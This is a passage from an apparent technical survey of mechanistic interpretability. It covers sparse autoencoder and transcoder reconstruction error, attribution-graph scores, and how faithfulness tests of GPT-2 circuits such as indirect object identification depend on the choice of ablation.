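Sun and colleagues then tried to work out what the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B represent. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, which is always relevant to predicting the next token. Others, found only at the end of the model, raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a certain letter. These letter latents made up about 20% of the dense latents at layer 25. Another 40% lay largely in directions that barely change the last matrix's output, so they have little direct effect on which token the model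 predicts. At least one pair of these helps to set how confident the prediction is, apparently through the rescaling step before the last matrix. Removing the pair changed the model's confidence, but much less when that step was frozen.

The most unusual group of dense latents seems to have no fixed meaning. One pair appeared to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of such a pair and had another language model judge which of the two topics the resulting text was closer to. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. These latents may act as placeholders that track the current topic, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general meaning that people fail to recognize. They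 explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

Dense latents are only indirect evidence about the error, because they are part of what the SAE did represent. They show that the residual stream carries signals present on a large share of tokens. If such a signal is spread over many directions, an SAE limited to 50 or 60 active latents per token cannot represent most of it, and what it misses ends up in the error. In Engels and colleagues' account, this would be part of the linear error that persists however large the dictionary is. Nobody has measured how much of the error it makes up.

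### Curved features

A latent is a single direction, which suits a feature that varies only in strength. Some features may instead take up several dimensions, such as one whose values lie around a circle. A feature whose possible values form a curve or surface is called a feature manifold. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the Mistral and Llama models.

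Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. This improvement stopped only after dozens of latents. They call this tiling. Despite the lower loss, 24 latents for different arcs do not obviously describe a circle better than eight do. Latents used this way are also unavailable for other features.

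To work out how bad this could get, they assumed that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β) when the SAE gives it n latents. Combined with the frequencies above, the best way to share out the latents gives the i-th most common feature a number proportional to:

i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is smaller, the most common features take up the same share of the latents at any dictionary size, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, an SAE with a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. One curved feature may be enough to keep the number of features found far below the number of latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million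 features.

Tiling could also make the loss appear to have a floor. When β is smaller than α, the total loss falls as N^(−β). At a β of 0.05, a dictionary a thousand times as large would reduce the loss by only 29%. Over the range of sizes that researchers train, such a slow decline would be hard to distinguish from a constant.

There is little sign so far that this happens in real models. In the experiments with circles and spheres, every point was the same distance from the center. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, which is more realistic because features differ in strength, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. Tiling should also leave many latents pointing in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but they did not find many of these in Gemma Scope. A few SAEs had between 10 and 100 such latents, many of which responded to single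 digits or letters. In the one SAE they checked closely, the neighbour was always a latent that never activated.

They leave the question open because they know neither α nor β for a real model. Their estimates of α are rough. They infer a value of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents activate. But under their own formula, the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives 0.07 to 0.34. None of their experiments used GPT-2 or Pythia.

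### A few very large activations

The few tokens with very large activations make one direction dominate the variance. They could also add to the error in other directions by using up latents. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that about 63 of the 64 active latents on these tokens pointed at least partly along the dominant direction, which left almost none for anything else.

To measure how much error this causes, they removed the direction from the activations, trained a new SAE on what was left, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. The table shows the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained at each model's middle layer.

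| Model | Total, ordinary SAE | Outside the dominant direction, ordinary SAE | Outside it, direction handled separately | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.4% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 2.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.0% | 14.9% | 14.7% | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28.4% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 33.9% |

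Handling the direction separately removed a third of the remaining error in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only about 1% to 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia. Large activations therefore hide most of the error in GPT-2 and Pythia without causing much of it. The direction's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was over 90% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.

Large activations do more harm to the dictionary itself. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction v from two latents that each point partly sideways, along some perpendicular direction u:

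(cos θ · v + sin θ · u) + (cos θ · v − sin θ · u) = 2 cos θ · v

The sideways parts of the two latents cancel. Removing either latent leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which damages the activation and makes the removed latent look important. Many choices of u and θ work equally well, so SAEs with different random starts learn different latents. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of a GPT-2 small SAE by how much the model's loss rose when each was removed. Of the top 50, about 47 had no close match in a second SAE that differed only in its random start.

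A small penalty on the strength of active latents raised the share of the most important latents that reappeared in another SAE from 6% to 95%. However, the error outside the dominant direction stayed at 13.9%.

The table also shows that the error outside the dominant direction grows with model size in the Pythia family, from 11% in the smallest model to 28% in the largest that Delisle and Tan tested. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, but always 64 active per token, so the SAEs for larger models had to represent more with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from the GPT-4 family. With the number of active latents fixed, SAEs for larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added.

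## Does the model use what the autoencoders miss?

The model uses at least part of what SAEs miss, so the error isn't all noise that later layers ignore. When researchers remove the errors from Pythia-70M's residual stream, the model loses most of its ability to do a grammatical task. In Gemma 2 9B, restoring either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error improves the predictions. Some of the error seems harmless, though, because SAEs trained to preserve a model's predictions can do less damage to them while reconstructing its activations less accurately.

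### Comparing the error with random changes

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors in GPT-2 small with random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced each activation x with its SAE reconstruction and, separately, with a random point at the same distance from x. Over two million tokens, reconstructions in the residual stream raised the loss and the KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

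The SAEs' reconstructions were shorter than the original activations, but this did not cause the gap. When Gurnee shortened the original activations by the same amount without changing their direction, the predictions hardly changed. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so it did not come from errors building up across a passage.

Random directions may simply be unimportant to the model, which could explain the result even if SAE errors don't fall in especially important directions. Suppose the later layers respond to only half of the 768 dimensions. A random change spreads evenly over all of them, so half of its squared length falls where it has no effect. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change's length, so an equally long change confined to the useful half would produce about twice the KL.

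In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation with more realistic random changes. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had earlier moved each activation toward another one, which is damaging in itself because it partly erases the original. Lee and Heimersheim instead added the difference between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂, to x, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. They used both real activations and artificial ones that varied in the same directions.

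These changes generally did about as much damage as the SAE reconstructions. At layer 6 the KL was nearly the same, whatever the SAE's L0, but at some other layers a gap remained. The SAE errors are less unusual than they first seemed, but still harmful. If the model ignored them, they would do less damage than a random mixture of its own activations.

The comparison can't show whether the damage comes from losing information or from pushing the activation somewhere unusual. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where a change at an early layer hardly affects later layers until it passes a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents do not have such plateaus. Real activations may have some structure that the latents lack, or the artificial ones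 may combine latents in ways that the model never does.

### Restoring one part at a time

If the nonlinear error were noise, putting it back would not help the model. Engels and colleagues tried this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They spliced in the SAE's reconstruction together with either the linearly predictable part of its error or the nonlinear part, and measured how much of the damage each one repaired:

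share repaired = (L_SAE − L_SAE+part) / (L_SAE − L_model)

Restoring each part of the error reduced the rise in loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part perhaps helped slightly more than expected. For example, if an SAE raised the loss by 0.20 nats and half of its error were nonlinear, restoring that half would reduce the rise to about 0.10 nats.

Larger dictionaries do not reduce the nonlinear error at this layer, so the model would still lose whatever that error contributes. But the experiment does not show that this error is made of features, because an unstructured error spread over the directions that later layers use would probably give a similar result.

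### Errors as parts of a circuit

Circuits built from SAE latents have to account for the SAEs' error, and Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did so in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by including it in the diagram. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, and split each activation into its reconstruction and an error, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The two parts add up to the original activation, so the model runs exactly as before. The diagram has a node for each latent and each error.

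They studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". After estimating how much each node affected the choice, they kept the most important nodes and replaced the rest with their averages. They scored the resulting circuit C by:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m measures how strongly the model prefers one verb form over the other, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node replaced by its average. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes achieved most of the full model's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to achieve half of the full model's performance.

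That comparison favors the latents too much, as Marks and colleagues point out, because a single error node is a vector of 512 numbers that can contain anything the dictionary missed. So they repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit could become, even with many more latents. Removing only those for the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. This makes sense because a residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct everything the earlier layers have written, so its error can affect all of it.

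*RelP* (2025) found the same pattern using a different method of estimating each node's importance. But it used the same SAEs, and better ones might give a different result. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes usually accounted for less of the effect in circuits from better SAEs.

The SAE errors contain something the computation needs, but they are not enough to do the task by themselves. When Marks and colleagues removed a few of the circuit's most important nodes and left all the errors in place, the model could no longer choose the right verb.

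### Replacing every MLP layer

Splicing in one SAE tests only one layer, and the rest of the model can partly compensate for the SAE's errors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced all the MLP layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse dictionaries in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. In the resulting "replacement model", these predictions replace the MLP outputs, and the attention layers run as usual.

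The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer Anthropic language model had 10 million latents. The replacement model using it had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

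Errors compound when transcoders replace every layer. The first transcoder outputs a slightly wrong vector. The next was trained only on activations from the intact model, so this input differs from its training data and may activate the wrong latents. It then adds its own error to the one it received. Transcoders that each do well separately can therefore produce a poor model when they run together.

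To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error back at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original model. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of the correction, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

They checked this by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each further layer. Larger dictionaries made the directions slightly less accurate and the sizes of the effects considerably less accurate.

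Error nodes also limit how far back an explanation can go. In the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues draw, called attribution graphs, an error node affects other nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where its contents came from. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capital letters, to write malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained latents related to refusal but could not show what had activated them.

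### Two scores for an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The weight of each connection in the graph is the direct effect of one node on another. They ignore the signs of these weights and rescale them so that the weights into each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its weights, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from that node to the output.

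The following invented graph has one input token, two latents and the logit of the predicted token. The first four columns of numbers show where each node's input comes from.

| Node | Input token | Latent A | Latent B | Error nodes | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Latent B | 0 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Logit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

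Latent A affects the logit directly (0.3) and through latent B (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45), which makes 0.75 in total.

The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the logit without starting at an error node. Here the token reaches the logit only through latent A:

replacement score = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

The error nodes supply the remaining 0.40.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each latent and for the logit, it takes the share of the input that does not come from error nodes, then averages these shares using influence as the weight:

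completeness score = (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8) / (0.75 + 0.50 + 1) = 0.82

The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If every node got 10% of its input from error nodes, the completeness score would be 0.90 for a path of any length, but the replacement score would be 0.73 after three steps and 0.48 after seven.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, on the 18-layer model, using 10 million latents in both cases. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones, a difference that could explain most of the gap in replacement scores. As a rough check, raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40,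 close to the measured replacement scores.

Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may be less accurate. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents at layer 1. If the original model strengthens the idea of Copenhagen over several layers, the cross-layer transcoder's graph leaves out part of what happens, even though it scores higher.

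Neither score covers how the model's attention is determined, because the attention patterns are frozen. A graph could therefore score 1 on both measures and still miss the main step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Their graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that an attention head attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it.

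### How large the gap is in a recent model

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, applied the same scores to Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. They trained cross-layer transcoders with 32,768 latents per layer and compared ways of choosing which latents are active. Per-Layer TopK activates the 10 strongest in each layer. Cross-Layer TopK activates the 360 strongest in the whole model, regardless of layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK also pools the selection across a batch of tokens during training, but uses fixed thresholds afterwards. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and it is harder to keep its number of active latents at a target.

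| Method | Active latents per token, whole model | Average FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even the best method left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged across layers. With 10 latents at every layer, the FVU was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and above 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK moved latents toward the middle, giving layer 16 about 14 of them and the last layer fewer than one on average. This reduced the FVU in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, so the allocation of latents is not the main reason the middle layers are hard to reconstruct.

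A larger dictionary would reduce the FVU, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU was proportional to the number of latents raised to the power of −0.16. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they trained, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many latents.

The completeness score can be 0.90 while FVU is 27% because FVU measures everything the MLPs write, while the completeness score measures only what reaches the logit and the active latents. Those latents may respond mostly to directions that the dictionary already represents. The replacement score was 0.617, so error nodes were still the source of 38% of the influence on the output.

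The methods also rank differently on the two kinds of measure. JumpReLU had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. The averages cover 100 prompts, chosen to leave out easy predictions.

### Training on the predictions instead

An ordinary SAE learns to copy activations, so it may spend latents on variation that the model never uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve its predictions instead. During training, they spliced each reconstruction into the frozen model and minimized:

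KL(spliced predictions, original predictions) + sparsity penalty

This end-to-end loss does not require the reconstruction to resemble the activation. An SAE might therefore reach the right output by making the later layers do something they normally don't. To discourage that, Braun and colleagues trained a second version with an added penalty for changing the activations at later layers. They compared three SAEs at layer 6 that did similar damage:

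| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active latents, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE. More than half of the ordinary SAE's increase in loss therefore came from representing the wrong things and could have been avoided without more active latents.

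The SAE trained only on predictions reconstructed the activations much less accurately at every layer from 6 onward, so the model may have been computing its output differently. The version with the extra penalty was clearly worse than the ordinary SAE at layer 6 but almost equal to it in the later layers. This version therefore gives better evidence that some of the variance at layer 6 does not matter to the model.

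The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a high-variance direction that Braun and colleagues found in GPT-2 small's residual stream. The ordinary SAE gives this direction more latents than the end-to-end versions do, but replacing its value with one from another input, at any token after the first, barely changes the model's output. An SAE that ignored the direction would therefore have a higher FVU but little effect on the output. The survey also notes that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's predictions learn different latents when trained from different random starts.

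It is less clear that end-to-end training finds latents that matter more. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2 small's activations along the directions of individual latents that were inactive at the time. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, latents trained only on predictions had the weakest effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that these latents point in more evenly spread directions, to which the model is less sensitive, but caution that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair.

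Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar mismatch on Gemma 3 4B and several other models. They kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer and passed the result through one learned matrix. This left much more variance unexplained than a transcoder did, but it changed the model's predictions less. Adding more terms to the reconstruction reduced the FVU without reducing the KL. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained their matrix partly to reduce KL, which may have given the neurons an advantage.

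### How bad the error can get

All these measurements are averages over ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the worst case near a given sentence. They made small changes to sentences, such as replacing words with synonyms, and considered a continuous region around the resulting activations at each layer. For an SAE, they wanted to know the largest error in any single coordinate, anywhere in that region:

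δ* = max over x in the region of ‖x − SAE(x)‖∞

Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so they bounded it from above and below. Searching for bad inputs gives a lower bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as the worst example found. Formal verification software gives an upper bound by proving that no point in the region exceeds it.

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the SAE's bound was below 1. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the software's weakness alone doesn't explain the increase. GPT-2's transcoders, which imitate an MLP instead of copying their input, generally had larger gaps. Ladner and Althoff argue that the later layers are too unfaithful to interpret meaningfully. That may be too strong, because δ is an absolute number and GPT-2's activations also tend to grow from layer to layer. A large error in one coordinate may have little effect on the predictions.

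Ladner and Althoff retrained OpenAI's SAE for layer 6 to keep the error small over the whole region, which lowered the upper bound by about 90%. The retrained SAE also used 81% fewer latents, about 14 per token. But they could prove only that two or three of the 20 strongest latents on the original sentence would stay among the strongest throughout the region. Part of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

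The guarantees apply to one layer at a time. The software cannot yet track a region of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from activations they had observed at that layer. The bounds therefore do not cover how errors compound when every layer is replaced.

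## How much of a behaviour do the known circuits account for?

Two of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small reproduce almost 90% of the model's performance on the tasks researchers chose to study. Those figures depend heavily on the test, and other reasonable tests of the same circuit give scores below 0% or above 100%. The tasks are also narrow, and nobody has assembled enough circuits to account for the model's loss on ordinary text.

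### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Researchers have studied the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) more than any other. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, one of which produced the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name (the indirect object, Mary) minus that of the other name (the subject, John). GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

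A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and giving the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 attention heads do roughly this:

| Class of heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous-token | Word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
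| Induction | Second "John" | Find that record, which also signals a repeated name |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | Final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from both |
| Name mover (3 heads) | Final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Final "to" | Copy the correct name if the name movers stop working |

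The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the logits using path patching. They ran the model on one sentence, but replaced a single head's output to a chosen destination with its output on a sentence about three unrelated people. If the logit difference fell, that connection mattered. They then checked what the heads do. For example, when a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among the five tokens it promotes most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

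GPT-2 small doesn't quite follow the method a person would use. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, but the position has the larger effect, so the model's rule is closer to "skip the name in fourth place" than to "skip John". Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

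Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C work normally and all others output their averages. The first test, faithfulness, compares this with the full model M:

|F(M) − F(C)| = |3.56 − 3.10| = 0.46

The circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, falling 13% short of the model's score of 3.56. The circuit gives the correct name odds of about 22 to 1.

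The backup heads showed that this test was not enough, because the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers. An account without the backup heads could still be faithful, but it would wrongly predict that the model fails without its name movers. The second test, completeness, therefore removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model:

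incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The two damaged networks differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads must affect the task in ways the account doesn't describe. The sets this search found mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation.

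The third test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that, once K is removed, also removing v changes the circuit's score. All 26 heads passed, although removing some of them changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the cruder circuit was less complete, but the sets found by search produced similarly large gaps in both circuits.

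The account led to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tried passages in which John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John instead. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account does not explain.

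### Comparing years, and suppressing copies

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit that includes MLP layers, which the IOI account leaves aside. The task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 small scores 81.7%, measured as the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones.

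Seven attention heads pass the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers use it. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year. Layer 11 mostly raises the logits of the first 50 or so of those years, which limits the length of the war the model predicts.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave most of the model sentences in which the start year ended in 01, and supplied the real start year only through the circuit's connections. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they instead gave the circuit's connections the 01 sentences and the rest of the model the real year, the score was −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to impossible years than to possible ones. The circuit also distinguished the year just after the start year from the one just before it more sharply than the full model did. Some part of GPT-2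 small outside the circuit therefore seems to make this distinction less sharp, but the circuit's score does not explain why.

Another approach is to study what one component does on all text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) did this for L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. The head lowers the correct answer's logit in the IOI task, which had seemed odd, but the same behaviour is often helpful on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

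To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from averaging out the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

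effect explained = 1 − KL(only copy suppression kept) / KL(head averaged out) = 76.9%

Restricting only which tokens the head could use kept 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it could write kept 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes. The account explains more, 88.1%, on the 1% of tokens where the head's effect is largest. It does not explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly.

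Copy suppression also explains part of the IOI circuit's resilience. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation for the lost name movers to this effect. The rest comes from heads that work differently, including the backup name movers.

### Induction heads on web text

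An induction head helps to continue a sequence that has occurred before. If "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", appears early in a passage, the head helps to predict "ley" the next time "urs" appears. In the usual explanation, a head in an earlier layer marks "ley" as having come after "urs". When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with this mark and copies it.

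*Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests this explanation in a two-layer language model that has attention heads but no MLPs. Causal scrubbing turns an explanation into a claim about which information each part of the model needs. Researchers then replace the activations that carry any other information with activations from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the loss should not rise.

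The researchers measured the model's loss on web text, counting only tokens where induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 nats, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received unrelated text, so the explanation had to account for a gap of 0.053 nats. They separately tested the three inputs to an induction head: the query and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies.

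| Explanation tested | Query | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens for the query and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also lets several first-layer heads run unchanged | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces most of those heads' behaviour with a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
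| Adds exceptions for quotation marks and a few short words | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The usual explanation recovered only 35% of the gap, although each of its parts recovered more on its own. In every row, the combined result is close to the product of the three separate results. For the first row, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. So explanations of single parts can look good and still combine into a poor one.

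The researchers reached the highest score, 91%, by letting some first-layer heads run unchanged without explaining what they do. The explanation that scored 89% is more informative about the mechanism. Scores were lower when the researchers evaluated all tokens instead of the selected ones.

### Why 87% reproduced is not 87% understood

A faithfulness score doesn't measure how well researchers understand the components they kept in the circuit. Keeping the entire model would give a perfect score without explaining anything. Judging an explanation also requires knowing how large the circuit is and how precisely researchers can describe its parts.

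In the IOI result, the 87% refers only to the choice between two names. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half the time it would continue the sentence in some other way. The logit difference does not measure how the model determines whether a name should come next. The circuit also does not do this alone, because mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next and the MLP layers are all left intact.

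An average can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% even though it is wrong by 1 on each prompt. If researchers calculated a percentage for each prompt first, they would get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Both problems affect the IOI circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave substantially higher scores than the original method. The middle half of the individual scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

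### Scores that move with the ablation

Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any test of a circuit, including what to ablate, what to replace it with and at which tokens. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. When they varied these choices for the IOI circuit, its score ranged from below 0% to above 100%:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score.
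- Using activations from another sentence instead of an average lowered it.
- Ablating at every token, instead of respecting the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.
- Computing the averages over more sentences raised it.

The IOI account specifies particular connections at particular positions, so testing exactly those should be fairest. That test gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit on its own favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Wang and colleagues might have built a different circuit if they had used this test.

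Different ablations partly test different things, so their scores can differ without being arbitrary. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose program they know exactly, because a compiler wrote its weights. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing this information with that from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the connection look unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model, which makes the connection look essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but all three found the right circuit once the researchers defined "right" using the same kind of ablation as the search.

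The ablation method also changes what a circuit must do in IOI. Under mean ablation, the circuit only has to pick the correct name, while under zero ablation it must also determine that a name should come next. Faithfulness scores therefore need to be reported with the ablation method, though this does not remove every problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and replacement with other activations gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

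### Does one task have one mechanism?

A circuit is less informative if it works only for the sentences used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of each task. For example, they added a third person to the IOI sentences, changed active sentences to passive ones or replaced names with letters. For each version, they used an automatic method to find a circuit containing the most important 5% of connections. They then tested each circuit on the other versions.

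In six of the seven pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) task versions compared in GPT-2 small, the circuit for one version worked on the other, but not vice versa. In the seventh pair, neither circuit worked on the other version. For continuing a repeated sequence, both circuits worked on each other's versions in all three pairs. Across GPT-2 small and two larger models, circuits worked in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7.

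A one-way result is hard to interpret because the circuit that works on both versions may include the other mechanism, or the two mechanisms may only overlap. Rai and colleagues also used automatically found circuits, so they did not directly test the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand.

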